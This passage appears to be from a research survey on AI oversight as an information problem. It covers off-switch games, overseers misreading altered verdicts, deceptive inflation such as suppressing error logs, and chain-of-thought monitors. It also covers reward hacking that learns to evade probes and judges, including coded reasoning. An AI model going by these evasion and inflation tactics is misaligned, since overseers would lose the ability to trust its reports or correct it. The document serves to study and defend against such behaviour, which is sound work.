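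A designer who wanted the AI to keep waiting could require it to. The human would then use the same answers for both types of code, and the average would be $(1 + 6)/6 = 7/6$. Her better information would still be useful, but the requirement would lower the pair's average by 1/6.

That may be a reasonable tradeoff. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* points out that the payoffs in such a model may leave out part of what people care about, so people shouldn't always want the policy that maximises those payoffs. The model also has only one round and assumes that asking takes no effort.

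Keeping the AI ignorant can also backfire. In another example, an AI can try to fix every bug in a programmer's code, at the risk of adding new ones. For a novice, this gains 2, 3 or 4, depending on whether there are few, some or many bugs. For an expert, it loses 4, loses 1 or gains 2. The programmer knows her own skill, and the AI sees the bugs. If the AI can tell all three levels apart, it waits when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many, and the pair averages 11/6. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it goes ahead in both cases and waits only when there are few bugs, and the average falls to 5/3.

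Messages from the AI have a similarly uneven effect. An AI that can report everything it sees can always wait after doing so. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* argues that a slightly larger set of possible messages can turn an AI that always waits into one that almost never does. In the paper's example, always waiting does just as well as almost never waiting, but raising one of the payoffs by half breaks the tie and makes the claim hold. The AI uses its two messages to report the two rare situations and acts without waiting in the common one. With a third message, it could report all three situations and always wait again.

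A more informative channel raises the best payoff an AI and its overseer can reach, but it doesn't by itself make the AI defer to the overseer. How often the AI defers depends on how the two must divide decisions to reach that payoff.

### When the human ignores the request

So far, the human has treated a request for approval as evidence. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) examines what happens if she doesn't. It builds on *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), in which an AI chooses whether to act or ask and a human chooses whether to trust it or step in. In Tong's version, only the human knows her values and only the AI knows whether its proposal is sound.

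In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing, which the human operator can't see from the floor. By her values, the retrieval is worth +430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a bad shelf. The robot doesn't know her values, and thinks it equally likely that she would be content with the retrieval either way. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and stepping in carries none.

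Suppose both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is bad. The operator then learns everything she needs to know from a request, and she stops the retrieval if she minds the damage. When the shelf is bad, asking subtracts 100 from the payoff and has an even chance of adding 840, for an average gain of 320. Shelves are bad 30% of the time, so the average gain over never asking is 96 per retrieval. Asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that she minds is above $100/840$, or about 12%, however rare bad shelves are.

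If the operator instead relies on her prior beliefs, the retrieval looks worthwhile to her:

$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49.$$

Even if the robot asked, the overseer would treat its signal as noise and let it go ahead. She would step in only if she thought the chance of a bad shelf was above about 34%. The robot gains nothing by asking, so it saves the 100 and carries out a retrieval that it knows will probably topple the stack, even though it shares her goals and could send her a perfectly informative signal.

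In Tong's model, repetition can correct this. A bad shelf causes a toppled stack or a dropped item 90% of the time, and a sound one never does, so the operator usually learns the truth from the first accident. The robot can also make a request that she will ignore in that round but take into account from the next round on. Always asking about a bad shelf then beats never asking if the chance that she minds is above 12% divided by the discount factor, the weight each round carries relative to the one before. With a factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 13%. Tong compares this policy only with never asking, and leaves open how best to combine requests with letting the operator learn from accidents.

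## What is lost when the overseer misreads the signal?

The warehouse operator gained nothing from a perfectly informative request because she treated it as noise. An overseer can also make the opposite mistake and trust a signal that an AI has altered. Blackwell's theorem covers neither mistake, because it assumes that the overseer knows which channel she has and uses it optimally.

### Garbling and misreading

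Suppose that accepting faulty work in the review example has a payoff of −2. The honest review is then worth $0.45 - 2 \times 0.05 = 0.35$. If an AI rewrites every fail as a pass, the verdict carries no information. An overseer who knows about the rewriting rejects everything and gets 0. A naive overseer still thinks that work that passes has a 90% chance of being sound, so she accepts everything and averages $0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = -0.5$, which is worse than the 0 she would get with no review.

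Her total loss of 0.85 has two parts:

$$\underbrace{(0.35 - 0)}_{\text{garbling}} + \underbrace{(0 - (-0.5))}_{\text{misreading}} = 0.85.$$

The first part of the loss is how much less the overseer can gain from the altered review than from the honest one, if she makes the best use of each. The second is how much less she actually gains from the altered review than she could. Blackwell's theorem concerns only the first part. The second part comes from deception, because it exists only if she has a false belief about the channel.

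If the AI reverses every verdict, it destroys no information, so all the damage comes from misreading. A naive overseer then accepts 10% of the sound work and 90% of the faulty work, which averages −0.85. Misreading is harmless when it doesn't change the overseer's decision. If the AI blindly rewrites a share $t$ of the fails as passes, accepting whatever passes averages $0.35 - 0.85t$. This stays above zero until $t$ reaches about 41%, and up to that point a well-informed overseer would accept the same work as the naive one, who is too confident in each pass.

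The overseer might notice if the AI rewrites every fail as a pass, because the honest review never passes more than 90% of a large batch, even if all of it is sound. Partial rewriting is harder to notice. If the AI rewrites half of the fails, 75% of the work passes. The honest review would also pass 75% if the share of sound work had risen from 50% to 81%, so she could easily mistake the rewriting for an improvement in the work.

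### Overseers who know the channel but overreact

An overseer can also know the channel and still draw the wrong conclusion from its signal. Suppose she overreacts to evidence by squaring every likelihood ratio. Accepting faulty work still loses 2, so she should accept only work with odds of at least 2 to 1 of being sound. Without a review, the odds are even and she correctly rejects everything. If she sees the original review with 35% of its verdicts flipped at random, work that passes has odds of about 1.6 to 1, but she reads them as 2.7 to 1. She therefore accepts it and averages $0.31 - 2 \times 0.19 = -0.07$, which is worse than having no review, even though the review is informative.

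*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) studies which ways of forming beliefs avoid this problem. An agent must follow Bayes' rule if she always prefers more information and can always exploit strictly more of it in some decision. The paper distinguishes the value an agent assigns to information from the value an outside observer with correct beliefs would calculate. If the agent doesn't follow Bayes' rule, information may have a positive value only in her own view. The naive overseer is in a similar position, since she would consider the rewritten review worth having.

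*Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) concludes that ranking channels by garbling matches a consistent ranking by payoffs only if the overseer's rule for forming beliefs is essentially Bayesian. For other overseers, a designer can't assume that the less garbled (Blackwell-dominant) channel is more useful.

### Learning from people who see only part of what happened

Misreading matters more when an AI learns from the overseer's judgements, because training then rewards whatever she overrates. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this for training in which people compare two examples of behaviour, as they did for the robot hand.

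Let $s$ be everything that happened in one attempt at a task, and $G(s)$ its true total reward. The evaluator sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file. She then assigns a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$ to each possible history $s'$ and judges the attempt by its expected reward under those beliefs:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

Standard training assumes that the overseer saw everything, so it treats her judgement of what she thinks happened as a judgement of what did happen. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and observations that don't vary at random, standard training learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. It therefore favours the policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, whereas the designers wanted the policy that maximises $J$, the average of $G$.

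The overestimation error of an attempt is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which $G$ exceeds $G_{\text{obs}}$, or zero. Write $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$ for their averages under a policy. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, which here is the truly best one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher $\bar{E}^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, so it looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more.
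- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower $\bar{E}^-$ and a lower $J$, so it corrects the evaluator's low opinion at the expense of the work.

Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. Spending the full hour on last week's work gives the advisor a more accurate picture but leaves no time to plan the next steps.

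Their main theorem is that if training selects a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly best policy doesn't maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, then the selected policy must show at least one of these failures. A short argument explains why. For every policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-.$$

The selected policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the left-hand side is larger for it. Its $\bar{E}^+$ must therefore be higher than the best policy's, or its $\bar{E}^-$ lower. If its $\bar{E}^+$ is higher, this is deceptive inflation, because its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is also higher. If its $\bar{E}^-$ is lower, this is overjustification, because its $J$ is also lower. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in terms of size, that a worse policy can look best only if the evaluator's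 error favours it by at least as much as it loses in true reward.

Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything, and both depend on the evaluator not knowing the policy. If she knew it and reasoned perfectly, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ even if she saw nothing, because she could work out the policy's average reward directly. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic, but it shows that a garbled signal produces inflation only if the evaluator also misreads it.

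### Hidden error messages

In the paper's main example, an AI installs drivers for a graphics chip and may then try to install CUDA. It can add a command that suppresses error messages. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1, and successfully installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5, or 6 if the AI hides the failure. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the AI either stopped there or hid a failure. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability she assigns to a hidden failure.

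The table shows average rewards in two of their settings. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and her suspicion is 50%. In the second, it installs 10% of the time and her suspicion is 90%.

| After installing the drivers, the AI | First setting: true | First setting: apparent | Second setting: true | Second setting: apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
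| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, training selects the policy that suppresses errors, which is an example of deceptive inflation. The evaluator rates a hidden failure at −2 on average because she thinks the AI may have stopped, whereas she would rate a visible failure at −4. If her suspicion were above 5/6, training would select the best policy, which logs errors.

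Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always help. In the second setting, CUDA is so likely to fail that the AI should stop after installing the drivers. But the evaluator would take the short log as a sign of a hidden failure, so training selects an overjustifying policy, one that tries to install CUDA and openly fails most of the time.

Suppressing errors in the first setting does not necessarily destroy information. If the AI always tries to install CUDA and always suppresses errors, a message appears only when the installation succeeds. An evaluator who knew this could recover every outcome from the log, so the log is as informative by Blackwell's standard as one with error messages. The harm comes entirely from her not knowing which policy produced the log.

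An evaluator who is too trusting can also reward an AI for doing nothing. In a second example, an AI installs Python and should then install NumPy, a library whose installer reports only errors by default. If NumPy doesn't appear in the log, either the installation succeeded or the AI never tried it. If the evaluator is 90% sure that it succeeded, skipping NumPy looks worth 5.5 but is worth 1. Trying the installation, which succeeds half the time, looks worth 2.75 but is worth 3. If she is only 10% sure, training selects an option that prints a long report to prove that the installation worked, although she would rather not read it.

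### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If designers knew how an evaluator misreads her observations, they could correct for it. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators in four settings of the CUDA and NumPy examples. Training that used the evaluator's actual beliefs found the best policy in three of the four settings, while standard training found it in none.

The first CUDA setting was the exception. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI would have suppressed an error, so the evaluator's feedback reveals only an average of the values she assigns to success with suppression and success without it. A reward function that greatly favours success with suppression fits her feedback as well as the true one does. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for the set of changes to the reward that don't affect her feedback. The NumPy example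 has no ambiguity. The second CUDA setting has the same ambiguity as the first, and they attribute the good result there to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

Real evaluators don't assign probabilities to complete histories of what a computer did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore represents an evaluator's beliefs by how strongly she thinks each of a list of features is present. The score she gives is the sum of those strengths, each multiplied by how much she values the feature.

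Suppose the features in the robot hand example are holding the ball and being near it. From the front, a hovering hand appears to have both, and the evaluator scores the clip 10. From the side, she sees that the hand is only near the ball and scores the clip 0. A system given her beliefs about each clip can infer that nearness is worth 0 and holding is worth 10. It can then score hovering at 0, even in the front-view clip she scored 10. Without the side view, it couldn't determine which of the two features she valued.

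Lang and Forré prove more generally that the system can recover her true values if the actual features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features she believes she sees in various observations. Her beliefs about individual clips can be wrong, as long as those beliefs are varied enough and the system has an accurate model of them.

It also has to know what the hand was actually doing, and nobody has a full list of the features people care about. Lang and Forré show that an exact list isn't necessary. A larger set of features is enough if a linear formula translates it into the evaluator's own features in a way that matches her beliefs about each observation, and if her feedback still determines the values. They suggest looking for such a set inside large pretrained models, but leave the experiments to future work.

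The learning system can also have mistaken beliefs. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a system that must infer hidden facts before it can learn from people's comparisons. Collecting more comparisons reduces part of the system's error but doesn't remove the part that comes from its inaccurate model of the environment.

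Li and colleagues object that modelling an evaluator's beliefs requires someone to specify the possible beliefs in advance, which doesn't work for open-ended tasks in ordinary language. They instead train a monitor to read the full record of what the AI did and report any deception. A separate verifier checks the report, and the AI loses reward if the verifier confirms the deception. The monitor's reward should be $c$ for exposing real deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and $-c$ for anything else. A correct report should therefore score at least $c$ more than a wrong one, and it still scores higher when the verifier makes errors, provided the average error is below $c/2$. The AI's penalty must also outweigh whatever it gains from the evaluator's errors. This method removes the need to model how the evaluator misreads the record, but it depends on the verifier reading the monitor's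 reports correctly.

### When less information helps

So far, the overseer has chosen the action that looked best to her. But people also make mistakes when they choose, and when they do, a more informative signal can lead to worse decisions even if they interpret it correctly.

In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person must run a command with one of two options. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. An assistant can show her the manual, which reveals which option is better and by how much, or a summary, which reveals only which is better. The summary is a garbling of the manual. Someone who never made mistakes would average 4 with either document.

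Emmons and colleagues assume that she follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, so she makes more mistakes when the options seem closer in value. With the manual, she averages

$$\frac{1}{2} \times 7 \times \frac{e^7}{e^7 + 1} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{e}{e + 1} \approx 3.86.$$

With the summary, she always sees an expected difference of 4, and averages

$$4 \times \frac{e^4}{e^4 + 1} \approx 3.93.$$

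With the manual, she picks the wrong option less than 0.1% of the time when she learns that the difference is 7, but 27% of the time when she learns that it is only 1. With the summary, her error rate is 1.8% in both cases. The first half of Blackwell's theorem fails here because it assumes that the person with the manual can imitate someone with the summary. To do so, she would have to ignore the size of the difference, which the Boltzmann model doesn't allow.

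The result depends on how error-prone she is. Emmons and colleagues prove that people who choose almost at random do at least as well with more information as with less. If $\beta$ is 0.1, she averages 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary, because knowing when the stakes are high makes her choices less random in those cases. In this example, the summary is better only when $\beta$ is above about 0.8.

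The manual is described as long and easy to misinterpret, but the calculation doesn't use its length. The effect comes from the assumption that people are careless about small differences. A designer who wanted to shorten reports for this reason would need to know whether real overseers make that kind of mistake.

### Monitors that misread a model's reasoning

Machine monitors can misread signals too. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that read a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The monitor uses the task and this reasoning to predict something about the output, such as whether a program will cheat on its tests.

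They compare a real monitor with an ideal one. The ideal monitor knows how likely the model is to produce each output after that reasoning, and can judge each output correctly. The real monitor has only approximations of both. Accuracy is the share of cases in which a monitor's most likely answer is right, and the difference between the two monitors satisfies

$$\left|\text{Acc}_{\text{ideal}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{real}}\right| \le \sqrt{2\,(\text{information gap} + \text{elicitation error})}.$$

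The information gap measures how far the monitor's expectations about the output differ from what the model tends to produce after such reasoning. The elicitation error measures how far the monitor's judgement of an output differs from the correct judgement. Both are averages of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of difference between distributions used in the model of shaded advice.

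Suppose a model writes ordinary-looking steps that it uses as a secret code for "hard-code the test answers". A monitor that doesn't know the code has an information gap, so it will expect an honest program. Another monitor might correctly expect the hard-coded answers but make an elicitation error by accepting the model's excuse for them.

A designer can reduce the information gap by choosing a monitor that predicts the model better, or by training the monitor on examples of the model's reasoning and outputs. A more capable monitor, more computing time or better instructions can reduce the elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which have limited ability to hide messages in their reasoning. If a model does encode its reasoning, the best monitor may be the model itself, because using its own predictions leaves no information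 gap. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to write coded reasoning was its own best monitor.

Both terms measure misreading. If the reasoning contains no sign of cheating, even the ideal monitor will miss the cheating, and the bound doesn't include that loss. Anwar and colleagues separately show that reading the reasoning can raise the ideal monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2I}$ compared with reading the task alone, where $I$ is the Shannon information that the reasoning adds about cheating.

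The bound on the loss from misreading is loose, allowing 20 percentage points even when the information gap and the elicitation error are each only 0.01. The loss also may not show up in accuracy. When every fail has become a pass, a naive overseer who accepts everything judges half of the work correctly. Nobody could be more accurate using those verdicts alone, but misreading them still lowers her payoff.

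## What does training on a signal do to the signal?

Training an AI against a monitor can change how often the monitor is wrong, even if the monitor itself stays the same. Training favours whatever scores well, including hacks that the monitor tends to miss. Error rates measured before training therefore describe behaviour that the AI may soon abandon, and a ranking of monitors based on those rates may not hold after training.

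### How a ranking reverses

A monitor's detection rate is an average over the kinds of hack an AI produces. If a share $m_k$ of its hacks are of kind $k$, and the monitor flags that kind with probability $d_k$, the detection rate is

$$D = \sum_k m_k\, d_k.$$

Suppose a selective monitor catches 99% of obvious hacks and 30% of subtle ones, and wrongly flags 10% of honest work. If 90% of hacks are obvious, it catches $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 92.1\%$ of all hacks. An erratic monitor errs at random 10% of the time, so it catches 90% of hacks of either kind and also flags 10% of honest work. Both have the same false-alarm rate, so the monitor that catches more hacks Blackwell-dominates the other, and at first that is the selective monitor.

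The table shows what happens as the mix changes. The values assume that half of all work is hacked, that accepting honest work gains 1, and that accepting hacked work loses 1.

| Share of hacks that are subtle | Hacks the selective monitor catches | Value of selective monitor | Value of erratic monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.1% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 13% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 64.5% | 0.27 | 0.40 |
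| 100% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Once more than about 13% of hacks are subtle, the erratic monitor dominates. This result, like the earlier one for obvious and subtle faults, depends on counting both kinds of hack as one state. If the overseer treats them as separate states, neither monitor ever dominates, because each is better at catching one kind.

Training can change the mix quickly. Suppose each round multiplies the share of every behaviour by $e^r$, where $r$ is its average reward, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. A hack gets a reward of 1 if the monitor doesn't flag it and 0 otherwise. Under the selective monitor, obvious hacks get an average reward of 0.01 and subtle ones 0.70, so the odds that a hack is subtle roughly double each round. The subtle share passes 13% in the first round and reaches 99% after ten. Under the erratic monitor, both kinds get an average reward of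 0.10, so the mix doesn't change.

A test before training wouldn't reveal this difference. Suppose honest attempts succeed 35% of the time and earn 1 if they succeed without a false alarm, for an average of 0.315. With the initial mix of hacks, hacking earns an average of 0.08 under the selective monitor and 0.10 under the erratic one, so both appear to deter hacking and the selective one appears slightly better. But under the selective monitor, subtle hacks on their own earn more than twice as much as honest attempts, so they take over during training, while hacking dies out under the erratic monitor.

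*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking in general as compression followed by search. A score assigns the same value to many different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, and training pushes the AI towards whichever is easiest to produce. The paper adds that updating the evaluator during training may not help, since the AI and the evaluator can adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots.

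### Training on human approval

In an early experiment with people as the monitor, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers within a few minutes, before and after the model was trained on human feedback (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for questions about long texts and by 18% for programming.

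In *Is the Evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" Valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later reviewed the code and reported bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to hack. They fixed the bugs for one of the experiments and did not find the effect. They didn't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. More recent experiments mostly use automated monitors and tasks where a program can label every hack, which makes changes in error rates easier to measure.

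### Monitors with random errors

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, in three environments with loopholes. They trained it without written reasoning, so the monitors judged only its answers or its internal activity. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

| Environment | What earns reward | How the model hacks |
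|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replaces the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer, or 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Agrees with the patient's wrong diagnosis |
| Biographies | Accuracy, quality and the number of facts, with the number of facts counting double | Invents facts |

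In the coding environment, the model learned to hack in every run without a monitor. Wong and colleagues then subtracted 3 points whenever a monitor flagged a response. The two realistic monitors were a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a larger language model acting as a judge. Most runs still ended in hacking.

They also simulated monitors that were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time by randomly flipping correct labels. Each is a garbling of a perfect review, and its errors have no pattern for the model to exploit. The 90% and 70% monitors matched or beat realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy at suppressing hacking and at preserving the model's ability to solve problems.

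This reverses a Blackwell ranking. In a benchmark before training, the judge caught 67.3% of hacks and flagged 3.5% of other responses. The random 70% monitor catches 70% of hacks and flags 30% of other responses. The judge is about 19 times as likely to flag a hack as another response, compared with 2.3 times for the monitor, and a pass from the judge is also stronger evidence that a response is not a hack. The judge therefore dominates the 70% monitor on the benchmark, but it was no better for training.

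Some of the judge's weakness was present before the model adapted. If the model solves a share $s$ of problems honestly, and a monitor has detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, then hacking averages $3.5 - 3d$ and honest attempts average $0.5 + 3s - 3f$. Hacking doesn't pay if

$$d - f \ge 1 - s.$$

The model solved about 35% of problems when hacking took off, so $d - f$ had to be at least 0.65 for honest attempts to average as much reward as hacking. The 90% monitor's $d - f$ was 0.80, at which honest attempts average 1.25 and hacking averages 0.8. The judge's was 0.64 on the benchmark, the probe's 0.41 and the 70% monitor's 0.40, so all three would have fallen short even if their error rates had stayed fixed. The 70% monitor matched realistic monitors partly because the realistic monitors performed so badly.

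Benchmark rates also did not predict which judge would work best. GLM 5.1, a more capable model, had a $d - f$ of 0.63, about the same as the original judge. But its accuracy fell less during training, and the model trained against it solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the model trained against the original judge. Wong and colleagues conclude that robustness and uncorrelated errors may matter more than accuracy before training.

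### How the monitors lost accuracy

The judge lost accuracy because the model changed what it wrote. In runs with the judge, hacks more often came with explanations or other text that made them look like ordinary work. Each of these features correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes. In the first three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same responses, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. The judges' errors overlapped so much that bringing in a new judge after training would have recovered little.

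Training can also make a probe less accurate by changing the internal activity it reads. Wong and colleagues measured this by running the same responses through the original and trained models and comparing the probe's scores. The model first moved towards hacks that the probe already missed. Its internal activity shifted only after hacking had become common, which lowered the probe's scores for similar responses. The shift was concentrated around the layer the probe monitored. The model had no access to the probe or its scores and received only the penalty.

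More specific training data for the probe helped in some runs. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe in place. The model never started hacking, and its internal activity didn't shift away from the probe. With seven new seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the internal activity shifted as much as it had with the original probe.

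How strongly the monitor influences the reward also matters. Light penalties left hacking almost unchanged, and heavier ones suppressed it more. But heavier penalties also made the monitor's score a larger part of what the model was learning to maximise. When a probe's penalty was proportional to its score and was given double weight, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that escaped the penalty.

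Easier problems reduced hacking without any change to the monitor. On the easiest set, 60% of unmonitored runs hacked, compared with 100% on the hardest. Hacking also started about 70 training steps later on the easiest set. By the inequality above, a monitor also needs a smaller gap between its detection and false-alarm rates when the solve rate is higher.

Wong and colleagues used these findings to redesign the monitors in the other two environments. They flagged more responses, used easier problems, and changed the judge or how they applied the probe. In medical chat, both monitors reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the original judge had no effect on hacking. The improved judge suppressed it completely, but the improved probe helped only slightly. Wong and colleagues report that no intervention fully removed hacking without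 some effect on performance.

### Training on the reasoning

Monitors can also read a model's chain of thought. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that put direct pressure on this reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google stopped showing the reasoning to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

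These figures measure different things. The share of hacks that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative drop of 28%. If hacks became 26% more common and the model mentioned hacking only when it hacked, the number of responses with a mention would have fallen by about 10%. Much of the 61% drop must then have another source. The model may have used fewer such words in each mention or stopped using them in honest work.

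### Misspecified rewards

Reasoning can also fail to reveal hacks when training puts no pressure on it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models from the same starting point. One of each pair received a reward that matched the instructions, and the other received a reward that favoured something else. The reward depended only on the final output. They used three open models and three tasks:

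- Write a response within a word limit, with a reward for exceeding it.
- Compare two responses that people had rated equally good, with a reward for preferring the one from Google's Gemini.
- Write a program that passes all tests, with a reward for passing some but not all of them.

The models with the wrong reward hacked 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that read the instructions and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the length task, some responses were three times the limit, though their reasoning was mostly about staying within it. On the coding task, the reasoning sometimes shrank to a phrase such as "Output code".

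A more capable monitor did only slightly better than a weaker one, and no better on the comparison task. The contradiction between the instructions and the reward doesn't fully explain the monitor's poor performance either. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the instructions, the monitor still did badly for two of the three models. It did better for gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning listed many topics to cover, a sign that a long response was coming.

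Another test suggests that the monitor sometimes missed information in the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt gave the hacking models' reasoning to the original, untrained models and had them write the final output. On the length task, these outputs exceeded the limit 85% to 93% of the time, although the limit had been set so that only about a tenth of the original models' responses would exceed it. The reasoning therefore contained something that led to long responses, even though the monitor usually did not flag it.

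On the comparison task, the reasoning often ended with the preference scores. A single strong preference for Gemini looks like an ordinary opinion, but an overseer who looked at many comparisons together could see that the model always preferred Gemini, even though people had rated the responses equally.

Yan and Hewitt tried to make the reasoning more revealing without assuming that anyone knew what the hack was. They showed another language model a sample of outputs with their rewards and asked it to describe what the reward favoured. One description was that the reward favoured the Gemini response regardless of quality. They then retrained the model from the beginning, adding the description to the prompt for half of the responses. They updated the model as if the prompt had not included the description, so that it learned to mention the reward unprompted.

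The monitor then caught 85% of hacks on average. Hacking fell only from 87% to 79%, and most of that drop came from one model on the length task. The method also caused false alarms. On the comparison task, the correct reward was accurately described as favouring ties regardless of quality, and the monitor flagged some correctly trained models that repeated this in their reasoning.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

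Anwar and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that helps predict their output. For each prompt $x$, the model writes 16 chains of thought $z_1, \dots, z_{16}$, each followed by an output. The reward for chain $i$ depends on how much more probable that chain makes its own output $o_i$ than the 16 chains do on average:

$$\hat{I}_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x).$$

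Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning chain and 0.05 after each of the other 15 chains. The average over all 16 chains is about 0.097, and $\hat{I}_i$ is about 2.1. If the output is equally probable after every chain, $\hat{I}_i$ is zero. The full method also adjusts for the length of the output and caps the reward.

Averaged over many outputs, this estimates the Shannon information that the reasoning carries about the output, given the prompt. Randomly deleting steps from the reasoning can't increase that information, so the reward discourages garbling. Like the truth serum for sycophancy, it needs no answer key. But Anwar and colleagues show that the information it measures has two parts. For a given prompt,

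$$I(\text{reasoning}; \text{output}) = I(\text{reasoning}; \text{hack}) + I(\text{reasoning}; \text{output} \mid \text{hack}),$$

where "hack" records whether the output is a hack.

A monitor for hacking needs the first part. The second part is everything else the reasoning reveals about the output, such as which variable names a program will use. Increasing only the second part would also earn the reward.

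Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models with 7 billion parameters in three environments. In one, programs had to pass only two visible tests, while a hidden third test checked whether they solved the general problem. In another, a mathematics grader accepted the right answer or any negative number. In the third, the model translated mathematical statements into the proof-checking language Lean, and the grader checked only that the result compiled.

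In the mathematics and Lean tasks, training on the task reward alone made the reasoning less revealing. The model wrote what looked like genuine reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, then gave an output that exploited the loophole. Adding a reward for satisfying a monitor of the reasoning made the reasoning even less revealing in all three environments. In the programming task, hacking declined for about 400 training steps, then returned once the model learned to write reasoning that fooled the monitor.

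The information reward kept the monitor's accuracy high. With it, the model unlearned hacking in the programming task and never started hacking in the mathematics task. In the Lean task, hacking declined but did not disappear. The monitor's final accuracy in the first two tasks was close to what Anwar and colleagues achieved with a reward that used the true labels, which developers wouldn't normally have.

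A model could try to earn the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained the larger GPT-OSS-120B on difficult science questions and told it that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of reasoning chains that included the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55%. A separate judge found deliberate attempts to game the grader in about 1% of cases, and the estimated information rose only a little. Copying has limited benefit because repeating an answer earns no reward if that answer is equally likely after every chain.

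The reward doesn't require the reasoning to be readable, so a model could earn it by reasoning in a secret code. Anwar and colleagues report that such codes didn't generally appear in their experiments, but acknowledge that they are possible in theory.

### Why a learner is not Blackwell's decision maker

Blackwell's theorem relies on the fact that an overseer with the better channel can add noise and act as if she had the worse one. In the coding experiment, she could do this by keeping 90% of the judge's flags and flagging 28% of the remaining responses at random. The result would catch 70% of the benchmark hacks and wrongly flag 30% of other responses, just like the 70% monitor.

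Training on the two would still have different effects. If the judge never notices a kind of hack, the noisy judge would flag it 28% of the time and the random monitor would flag it 70% of the time. The noisy judge is slightly less likely to flag such a hack than honest work. The added noise reproduces the random monitor's error rates for one mix of hacks, but not the incentive for each kind of hack, which is what training responds to.

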